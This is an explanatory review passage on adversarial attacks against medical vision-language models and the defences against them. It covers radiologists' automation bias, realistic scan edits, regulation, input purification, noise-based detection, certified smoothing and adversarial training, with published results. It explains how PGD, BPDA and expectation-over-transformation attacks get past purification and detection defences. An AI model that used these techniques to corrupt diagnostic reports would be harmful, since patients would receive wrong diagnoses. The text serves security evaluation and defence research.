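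Time also constrains an attacker who intercepts scans on their way to the model. An encoder-only attack can take more than a minute per image even on a high-end graphics processor, and a Raspberry Pi would be far slower. A universal perturbation avoids the delay, but those described earlier only disrupted the text and couldn't be used to remove a specific finding.

The fourth premise depends on where the attacker alters the image. Resizing, compression and changes to the display window can weaken a perturbation, so an attacker who changes the file just before it reaches the model has an advantage over one who changes it at the scanner.

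### Would a person catch the wrong report?

If a radiologist carefully reads every scan, a perturbation that leaves the disease visible may do no harm. The fifth premise therefore depends on how people use AI drafts.

The closest experiment is *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). One board-certified radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template for a normal chest or from a simulated AI draft. In half the cases, the researchers had planted one to three errors in the draft. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds.

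The result is encouraging but provides little evidence about attacks. Only about 15 of the reports began with a draft containing planted errors, and the paper doesn't state how many of those errors remained in the final versions. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. This would draw attention to an invented nodule but not to a missing one, and a missing nodule is the more dangerous result of an attack. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company, which one of them had co-founded.

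Experiments with simpler forms of advice are less reassuring. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly under either label. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians have also followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays after being warned that the system was unreliable.

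Experience seems to help readers resist AI errors, but not always enough. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced readers did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

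People may also be more suspicious of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI rather than a person. But overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because AI raised more false alarms.

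Checking a report's text without the image isn't enough to reliably catch an attack. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test with 200 reports containing planted errors, such as omissions and confusion between left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. These rates probably overstate how often a reviewer would notice a false "no pneumothorax", because a report from an attacked model may contain no contradiction or spelling mistake.

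Heavy workloads make radiologists less likely to compare each report carefully with the image. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* states that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes for each. Readers also don't reject AI reports just because of how they are written. In the large chest X-ray study cited in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers found 70.5% of AI reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

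None of these experiments used an adversarial perturbation. Together they suggest that people checking the reports would catch many wrong ones but can't be relied on to catch them all, particularly when the reader is inexperienced or rushed.

### Why not simply swap the scan?

The main objection to treating these attacks as a realistic threat is that an attacker who can alter a scan doesn't need adversarial noise. The same access would let them delete the scan, replace it with another patient's, or edit it to add or remove signs of disease.

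Finlayson and colleagues reply that a swapped image is easier to notice than a perturbed one. X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and flag any image already submitted under another name. A perturbed image passes both checks because it still shows the right patient. Cruder edits can also be noticeable. Mirsky and colleagues explain that each CT scanner leaves its own noise pattern, so a tumour copied from another scan may look out of place.

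The second reply is that a perturbation does not visibly change the scan. An auditor who later opens the file sees a genuine scan and a wrong report, which looks like an ordinary AI mistake. This helps someone committing fraud over months or years, but a radiologist who looks at the scan in time can still see the disease. The reply also holds only if nobody notices the noise, and researchers have rarely tested whether people do.

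Both replies hold for crude swaps but are weaker for realistic edits. Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative network to cut out a small block of a CT scan, refill it with cancerous or healthy tissue and paste it back. Three radiologists read 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and called 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with an added tumour and 87% of those with a removed one. A lung cancer screening model got every altered case wrong, although the attack hadn't been designed around that model's weights.

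| Change to the scan | Radiologist reading it | Comparison with the patient's earlier scans | Comparison with a hash made at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's scan | May notice different anatomy | Likely to reveal the swap | Reveals it |
| Realistic edit of the disease | Usually fooled in the CT test | May reveal a sudden change | Reveals it |
| Adversarial perturbation | Can still see the real disease | Unlikely to reveal it | Reveals it |

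A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash of each image as soon as they create it. Radiology Today's *Hackers Can Fool Radiologists and AI Software by Manipulating Lung Cancer Scan* describes a related measure, in which the scanner adds a digital signature that other devices can check. Either method would remove the perturbation's advantage over a swap if someone checks the code or signature and the attacker can't replace it. But an attacker could still interfere before capture, for instance by sticking a patterned patch on the lens of a retinal camera.

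The objection is therefore strong for hospitals where radiologists read every scan, because a realistic edit can fool both the radiologist and the AI. It is weaker where software makes the decision and people only check the images afterwards. The most plausible attacker is someone who already submits images to such a system and profits from its mistakes, rather than a stranger trying to harm a particular patient.

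### Documented cases and worst-case tests

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using an adversarial perturbation to change a real patient's report. Mirsky and colleagues' break-in was an authorised test using a dummy, and the attacks on medical VLMs used research datasets.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful one would look like an ordinary AI error unless someone had kept the original file. A simpler possible explanation is that criminals have easier ways to commit fraud or disrupt a hospital.

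Even if nobody ever uses adversarial attacks against patients, researchers can use them as a worst-case test of whether any small change within a budget can make a model fail. This test doesn't measure how often the model will fail in normal use. An optimised perturbation shows what a capable attacker might achieve, but random noise, like the control in the LLaVA-Med test, is a better guide to harmless variation between images. Neither test gives the probability that a patient will be harmed, which also depends on the other premises.

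### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It lists several threats, including model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to deceive a model. In its more general 2025 guidance on device cybersecurity, the FDA asks manufacturers to analyse possible threats and to use controls such as authentication and encryption, which mainly protect access to the image. The recommendations in both documents are not binding.

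Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, but this requirement doesn't yet apply to them.

Neither the FDA's draft nor the Act specifies which attack a manufacturer should test, what perturbation budget to use or how many wrong reports are acceptable. A company could test its product with a single FGSM step, which is much weaker than PGD, and still claim to have considered adversarial inputs.

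## Defences that clean, randomise or screen the image

A hospital that buys a VLM usually can't retrain it, but it can process each scan before the model receives it, without changing the model's weights. Software can remove part of the perturbation, mask it with random noise, or flag scans for which the model's output changes unusually when noise is added. The first two methods also risk removing signs of disease, because a faint abnormality and a perturbation can both be small changes in brightness.

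### Rounding, compressing and resizing

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of fewer brightness values. With 4 bits instead of 8, only 16 grey values remain, 17 steps apart. A pixel with the value 120 becomes 119, even if an attacker first raises it to 122. But a pixel that the attacker raises from 126 to 128 becomes 136 instead of 119. If a scan contains all grey values equally often, a change of 2 steps pushes about 2 in every 17 pixels over a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by 17 steps, so the average change is still 2 steps. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, the matched perturbation would therefore still shift the feature by about 11.8.

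Rounding works better on an X-ray's black background, where a pixel raised from 0 to 2 returns to 0. But it can erase real detail. A lung nodule with a brightness of 125 against tissue at 115 would disappear because both values round to 119.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. This often rounds fine-grained perturbations to zero and preserves broad shading, but it can also blur small calcium deposits in a mammogram.

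Shrinking a picture to half its width and height averages each group of four pixels. If an attacker raised two of them by 8 steps and lowered the other two by 8, the changes cancel, but if the attacker raised all four, the full change survives. An attacker who edits a large X-ray before the software shrinks it therefore needs a coarser pattern than one who edits the final input. Random resizing and padding changes the picture's size slightly and places it at a random position inside a border, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the encoder's patches. The picture loses little detail.

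None of these methods helps much when the attack changes the image's content instead of adding noise. Pal and colleagues tested smoothing and JPEG compression against their diffusion-based attack on X-ray classifiers. The classifier's AUC was 0.444 without a defence, 0.458 with smoothing and 0.465 with compression, all worse than guessing.

### Added noise and ComDefend

Adding random noise to the image can help protect real encoders because they aren't linear. An attack on them may depend on a precise combination of pixel values, which random changes can disrupt. Noise wouldn't work in the linear example. There, noise with a typical size of 0.03, or about 8 grey steps, moves the feature by only about 0.12 and leaves the attacker's shift of 11.8 in place. Noise also adds grain, which may hide fine detail or change the answer on a clean scan.

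ComDefend uses a neural network to compress and rebuild an image. The network is trained to keep the main content and leave out small, noise-like changes. How well it preserves a faint fracture or a small nodule depends on its training images.

*When Background Matters* tested its attack, MedFocusLeak, against both defences. The table compares GPT-4's scores for MedFocusLeak with those for M-Attack, an older method. The defended scores are approximate, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of noise and ComDefend.

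| Target model | MedFocusLeak, no defence | MedFocusLeak, defended | M-Attack, no defence | M-Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The defences weakened the attack but did not stop it. On Qwen, the score was still 0.51, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 that GPT-4 was supposed to give a report with unchanged clinical meaning. On BioMedLlama-Vision, it was 0.32, only just above that range, so the defences may have blocked most of the attack's effect. However, an average this low could still include a few seriously wrong reports.

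For GPT-5 and Gemini, the paper bases its claim of robustness on the similarity between the original and altered images. That similarity doesn't depend on either model's output, so it can't show whether a defence worked. The paper also gives no scores for clean scans after the same processing, so any loss of diagnostic accuracy is unknown.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds much more noise and then removes it with an image generator. The generator has learned to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones, so it should restore the picture without the perturbation. The first step is:

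x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · η

Here x′ is the attacked image, η is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. DiffPure, the best-known version, uses a fixed amount of noise. Under the noise schedule in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DiffPure's usual setting gives an α of about 0.94. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common for these generators, the noise is typically about 33 grey steps relative to the image. Noise of this size hides a perturbation of 4 steps, but it would also hide a faint nodule.

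The generator then has to fill in what the noise hid, using whatever was common in its training images. A generator trained mostly on normal chests might replace a faint abnormality with healthy tissue. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe this in *ADBM* as a trade-off between removing the perturbation and recovering the original data. Their method trains the generator to turn noisy attacked images into the clean originals.

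*Divide and Conquer* (2025) criticises DiffPure-style methods for adding equal noise everywhere, which damages normal pixels too. Its own method adds more noise to the pixels that the target model focuses on and less to the rest. On a scan, the noisier pixels may well be the ones that show the disease. The method could also leave much of a background attack such as MedFocusLeak in place, unless the attack has already drawn the model's attention there.

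Fu and colleagues' method, DiffCAP, adjusts the amount of noise for each image. It adds a little noise at a time and computes the image's embedding after each step. When two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and runs the generator. The idea is that an attacked image's embedding keeps changing until the noise overwhelms the perturbation. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure.

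Fu and colleagues compared these methods on 500 everyday photographs per test. The attacker had full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B but did not adapt the attack to the defence. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression, and CLIPure corrects CLIP's embedding of the image, not the image itself.

| Defence | Captions, unaltered (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered (accuracy) | TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 |
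|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 3.4 | 36.1% | 1.4% |

DiffPure almost fully restored the captions, but on unaltered pictures it cut accuracy on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, from 37.1% to 20.9%. Even DiffCAP lost almost nine percentage points. Smudging the letters on a sign can leave a caption correct but often makes a TextVQA answer wrong. Many medical findings also depend on small details, so TextVQA may be a better guide than captioning to how much accuracy these defences would lose on scans.

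DiffCAP's apparent improvement on unaltered captions probably comes from a different sample of images. In another test in the same paper, the score was 125.9 without DiffCAP and 122.2 with it. CLIPure failed because it corrects only the class token, while LLaVA writes its captions from the patch tokens.

DiffCAP also weakened a targeted attack that Fu and colleagues computed on surrogate models and transferred to MiniGPT-4. The similarity between the model's answers and the attacker's chosen text fell from 0.730 to 0.465, close to the 0.419 for unattacked images.

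### Purification on a medical report generator

Shang and colleagues appear to have published the only test of diffusion purification on a medical report generator. They applied four defences to X-rays altered by Medusa, their attack on systems that look up similar reports. They compared Medusa with older attacks, including ENS. An attack succeeded if the system falsely reported pneumonia.

| Defence | Medusa on LLaVA-Med | ENS on LLaVA-Med | Medusa on LLaVA | ENS on LLaVA |
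|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 20% | 51% | 17% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 55% | 29% | 51% | 22% |
| ComDefend | 57% | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| DiffPure | 43% | 19% | 39% | 18% |

DiffPure was the most effective of the four, but Medusa still succeeded against it on roughly two in five X-rays. The paper doesn't name the perturbation budget or the retriever for this test, so it is hard to calculate how much each defence helped. The ENS rates would fit BiomedCLIP at 8/255. If so, DiffPure reduced Medusa's success from 66% to 43% on LLaVA-Med and from 57% to 39% on LLaVA. The figures could also be averages over several retrievers.

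As in the undefended test, some of the successes may not be due to the perturbation, and Shang and colleagues do not report a rate for clean X-rays that went through the defences.

The test also can't show whether purification hides disease, because it used only X-rays that the system had classified as normal. If DiffPure made every chest look healthier, Medusa's success rate would fall while the system missed more cases of pneumonia. A fair test would run purification on X-rays with known abnormalities, including small ones, and count how many of these abnormalities the reports still mention.

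### Attacks designed for the defence

None of the medical tests above used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Their results therefore show how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

Some defences look strong only because they interfere with the attacker's gradient calculation, a problem called gradient masking. Bit-depth reduction, for example, rounds pixel values, and the gradient through the rounding step is zero. PGD therefore fails even though many harmful perturbations may still exist within the budget.

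An attacker can get around a rounding defence by applying the real rounding step to the image but computing the gradient as if the step changed nothing. The gradient is only approximate, but it often points in a useful direction. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It also works against a purifier whose gradient takes too much computation or is unreliable, provided that the purified image resembles the original.

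Random defences need a second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). If the software adds new noise each time, a perturbation computed for one noise pattern may fail on the next. The attacker therefore averages over many patterns:

maximise over δ the average of L( x + δ + η, y ) over random noise patterns η

An attacker who averages over many noise patterns can find a perturbation that works with most of them. The same method works against random resizing if the attacker averages over sizes and positions.

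Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against BPDA, alone and combined with EOT, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 122.2 for unaltered images, 115.9 under BPDA and 114.9 under BPDA combined with EOT. TextVQA accuracy under the same three conditions was 25.1%, 24.3% and 21.7%. These results are much better evidence of robustness than a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

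Even so, stronger adaptive attacks might have lowered the scores further. Adding EOT, which averages over noise, should normally help against a random defence, but across two models and four datasets it made the attack weaker in four of the eight cases. On OpenFlamingo, for example, the COCO score rose from 79.9 to 83.4. Either the attack used too few samples or steps, or chance variation hid the effect of EOT.

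### Detecting an attack by adding noise

Instead of repairing an image, a detector can hold it back for a person to check. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a detector for medical classifiers that answer yes or no. It works as follows:

1. The classifier scores the image from 0 (healthy) to 1 (diseased).
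2. The detector adds random noise and scores the image again. It does this eight times and takes the median.
3. If the score has changed by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image.

Weak noise barely changes the score of a clean image, so a clean image should pass. In an attacked image, the noise should disrupt the perturbation and move the score back towards its value before the attack. The threshold is twice the standard deviation of the score changes that noise causes in clean images.

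The researchers tested three classifier designs on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, using four attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Detection ranged from 81.7% to 99.8% across the 36 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, and the paper's headline figure is the highest of these.

Those averages exclude attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer. For one classifier on chest X-rays, the average detection rate in the main results was 99.1%. The rate was 86.1% in another test that included the failed attacks and used all 624 test images, again with 3.0% false alarms. A hospital would still want to know about a failed attack, even though it does no immediate harm.

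Even a 3% false alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 scans and an attacker has altered 10 of them. The detector would catch about 9 but also flag about 300 clean scans, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

The attacks were also unusually easy to reverse. The iterative ones stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed. This left many images just past the decision threshold, where a little noise could push them back. A real attacker could continue until the classifier was confident in the wrong answer. The perturbations were small too, with a strength of 0.001 to 0.01, while the noise that worked best overall had a strength of 0.03.

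Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can build an adaptive attack against their detector, because noise destroys information and an attack that resists noise is hard to create. They didn't try to build one, although they criticise a rival detector for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A direct way to try is EOT, in which the attacker averages over noise patterns to look for a perturbation that keeps the answer wrong both before and after the noise. If this succeeds, the score hardly changes and the detector raises no alarm. The claim is therefore unsupported, although only an experiment could show how easily such an attack would succeed within a given budget.

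The researchers didn't test the detector on generated reports, which have no single score to compare and can vary in wording even without an attack. A version for VLMs would have to generate several reports for every scan, and could compare their findings, such as whether each mentions a pneumothorax. Noise could also cause false alarms. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, weak noise sharply lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays.

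### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of robustness instead of searching for attacks. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain size can change the result.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ ("sigma"), and the top label wins with a probability of at least p, which is above 50%. The argument has four steps:

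1. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original image. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖ but doesn't change its shape.
2. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the top label from all others, and the perturbation moves the cloud straight towards it. No other arrangement with the same p loses more votes.
3. Along that direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. If a share p of the cloud lies on the safe side, the centre is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.
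4. The top label keeps more than half the votes until the centre reaches the boundary.

The guaranteed radius is therefore:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The software can't compute p exactly, so it uses a lower bound estimated from the noisy copies. If σ = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and the lower bound is 90%, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

This is an L2 radius, which limits the total length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A change of 2/255 to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of:

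√150,528 × 2/255 ≈ 3.04

That is more than nine times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee would cover a 2-step change to only about 1,670 values, or 1.1% of the image. The proof doesn't rule out the success of a larger attack, though such an attack may still fail.

Using more copies doesn't close the gap. If all 10,000 noisy copies received the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence would be about 99.93% and the radius about 0.80. At one second per copy, the calculation would take almost three hours. Stronger noise increases the radius, but noise of 0.25 is already typically 64 grey steps, enough to hide many subtle findings.

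### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a report

The proof relies on counting votes for a fixed set of labels. A free-text report has no such set, and 1,000 noisy copies of a scan could produce 1,000 different reports, none with a majority.

A hospital could instead ask a fixed question, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", and certify the yes-or-no answer. The guarantee would not cover the pneumothorax's side or size, or any other finding. Each finding would need its own guarantee, and the chance of an error would grow with each one. With 14 findings certified at 99% confidence each, the confidence that all the guarantees hold could be as low as 86%. The report might also contradict the certified answers, unless the software checks it against them.

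*SafeMed-R1* (2025) adds randomised smoothing to a retrained model for medical question answering, where short answers make votes easier to count. Fu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to VLMs that choose from a list of categories. For longer text, they argue only that a robust description requires a stable embedding. A small remaining shift in the embedding might still change a word such as "no".

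A guaranteed answer can also be wrong. In the tokenizer study, LLaVA-Med answered that none of the 20 chest X-rays showed pneumonia, although 10 of them did. If noise didn't change these answers, smoothing would certify all 20, including the 10 that were wrong.

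## Defences that retrain the model

In adversarial training, developers train a VLM on perturbed images so that it learns to describe them correctly. This makes many attacks less effective, but usually makes the model less accurate on clean images.

### An inner search and an outer update

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, set it out for VLMs. In simplified notation:

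minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L( θ, x + δ, prompt, y ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

As before, θ is the model's weights and L is the loss on the correct text y. For each batch of training images, the developer takes two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD to find perturbations that make the correct text as unlikely as possible.
2. Keep those perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to make the correct text more likely on the perturbed images.

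Adversarial training needs new perturbations for each batch because every update changes the model's weaknesses. Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with a three-step search takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training, and a ten-step search roughly eleven times as much.

The earlier example with 150,528 pixel values helps to explain why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In that example, the inner search has an exact answer. The worst perturbation shifts the feature by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 2/255 × 1,505 ≈ 11.8. Adversarial training therefore in effect penalises that sum. The model can reduce it by ignoring pixels that each carry little information, but thousands of such pixels together may help to identify a disease.

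Retraining also cannot protect findings that are too faint. Suppose two scans are identical except that one has a nodule 8 grey steps brighter than the tissue around it. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 steps can darken the nodule by 4 and brighten the same area in the other scan by 4. The two images are then identical, so no model can describe both correctly. Training against attacks of this size penalises a model for relying on such a small difference, even though a radiologist may need the model to report it.

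### Retraining only the encoder

Training a whole VLM this way is expensive, so many researchers retrain only the vision encoder. The best-known method is FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024). If f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one, the objective is:

minimise over f the average of [ the maximum over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² ], with the same limit on δ

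The inner search is the untargeted encoder attack described earlier, using squared distance, so in principle a developer could run it on unlabelled scans.

The formula compares the new encoder's output with the original encoder's output for the clean image. An unaltered image (δ = 0) is also within the budget, so the training keeps its embedding close to the original too. The language model already works with the original embeddings, so it can stay frozen. If the projector is linear, the shift that reaches the language model is at most the displacement times the largest singular value of the projector's matrix, so reducing the displacement lowers that limit.

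*Robust CLIP* compares FARE with TeCoA, an older method that uses text to guide adversarial training. The table shows the average squared distance from the original CLIP embedding on a standard set of photographs.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Images attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
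| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

With a training budget of 4/255, FARE cut the typical displacement of embeddings under attack from about 30 to about 9 (after taking square roots). But it also moved the embeddings of unaltered images by about 7, a shift the language model was not trained to handle. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced displacement under attack but increased it on unaltered images. TeCoA moved embeddings much further from the originals, so a frozen language model is more likely to misinterpret them.

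### AdPO: preferring the right description

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images by training on the model's own descriptions. For each photograph, the model describes the clean image and a perturbed version. Training treats the description of the clean image as the good text and the other as the bad text. The main part of the loss is:

−log σ( β × [ r(good text, clean image) − r(bad text, attacked image) ] )

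The function r is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing that text for that image and its probability before training. As before, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Lowering the loss makes the good text more likely for the clean image and the bad text less likely for the attacked one.

This alone doesn't teach the model what to write about an attacked image, so the model could replace one wrong description with another. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second term that makes the good text more likely for the attacked image. To save computation, they trained the encoder with a small language model of 450 million parameters, then moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B.

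The tests used 500 images per dataset and 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Every method used a perturbation budget of 2/255 in training.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO captions, unaltered (CIDEr) | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered (accuracy) | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 24.1% | 8.8% |
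| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 35.5% | 17.6% |

AdPO's caption score on unaltered images barely fell, and it was the most robust of these methods. Even so, an attack at 4/255 more than halved its caption score and halved its TextVQA accuracy. On unaltered images, FARE's TextVQA accuracy fell by 14% in relative terms, while its caption score fell by 5%. Diffusion purification also reduced TextVQA accuracy more than caption scores.

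Liu and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write five chosen sentences, one beginning "This patient needs", using 20 images for each sentence. At 4/255 and with 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded in all 100 attempts with the original CLIP, 3 with FARE and none with AdPO. The difference between FARE and AdPO could easily be due to chance. An attempt counted as successful only if the output contained the exact target text, so some failed attempts may still have produced wrong descriptions.

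### Robust encoders under a stronger attack

These defences change the model's weights rather than adding a separate filter, so an attacker who computes gradients on the retrained model is also attacking the defence. The measured robustness still depends on how hard the attacker searches. Malik and colleagues compared ordinary APGD with a stronger procedure that uses several correct captions or answers for each image, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images that resisted.

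They also questioned whether a robust encoder should stay close to the original CLIP. They tested encoders without this restriction and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with each one. To predict which encoders would suit a VLM, they learned a single matrix that mapped each encoder's embeddings onto CLIP's, then measured how well the mapped embeddings classified perturbed images.

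The most successful encoders were adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and text. The table includes AdvXLCLIP-L, which is about the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder. The table's captioning scores are averaged over two datasets and its question-answering scores over four, with 500 images in each dataset.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered (CIDEr) | Captions, APGD at 8/255 | Captions, stronger attack at 8/255 | Questions, unaltered (accuracy) | Questions, stronger attack at 8/255 |
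|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained adversarially only to classify photographs | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training of the rest of the VLM | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With the same budget, the stronger attack lowered FARE's caption score to a third of its value under APGD. A score under one attack is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may lower it. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO and found it better than FARE, but both remained weak under the stronger attack. In a targeted test on 25 images with three chosen captions each, FARE gave some protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255.

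Adversarial training of the rest of the VLM helped only when the encoder was already robust. When the researchers tried it with ordinary CLIP, the caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack reduced performance to zero on both tasks. They suggest the training damaged the link between images and text because the encoder's features were too fragile. Updating a robust encoder during this stage also lowered the caption score under the stronger attack, from 43.5 to 35.1, so they recommend freezing the encoder and training only the projector and the language model.

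All these encoders learned to resist perturbations on everyday or web images. A medical equivalent of AdvXLCLIP-L would probably need adversarial training on a very large collection of scans with text. Even the collection Google used to tune MedGemma's encoder was mostly patches from microscope slides.

### SafeMed-R1: answers to medical questions

*SafeMed-R1* applied adversarial training to a VLM that answers questions about medical images. The researchers started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, and used 88,995 image-question pairs, 17,662 of them for testing. The images were CT, MRI and cross-sectional retinal scans, ultrasounds, X-rays, microscopy images, and skin and retinal photographs.

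The training had a supervised stage and a reinforcement-learning stage. In the supervised stage, PGD made the correct response less likely and the weight update made it more likely again, as in the general formula. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model wrote several responses about each perturbed image, and another model scored their reasoning. Each response then received a value:

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

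Training made responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, while PGD searched for perturbations that lowered the expected score.

One version of the model went through only the supervised stage and answered directly. The other went through both stages and wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight image types.

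| Model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, not retrained | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, not retrained | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary training, direct answers | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary training, written reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training, direct answers | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training, written reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than three percentage points and preserved most of the accuracy under attack. The paper's headline gain of 59 points is relative to ordinary training on the same medical questions, which made the model far more vulnerable to attack than it had been. Compared with the original Qwen3-VL-4B, the gain under attack is about 25 points. That comparison is also uncertain, because the original model's scores for each image type are all whole percentages, which suggests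 that the researchers tested it on a smaller sample.

The attack formulas in *SafeMed-R1* use the gradient of the trained model, so the test seems to account for the new weights. However, the test used PGD, the same kind of attack as in training, and *SafeMed-R1* reports no exhaustive tests of other types or of adaptive attacks aimed at the model's reasoning. The description of the test also omits the perturbation budget and number of steps. A stronger attack, like the one that cut FARE's score to a third, might lower the 84.5% considerably.

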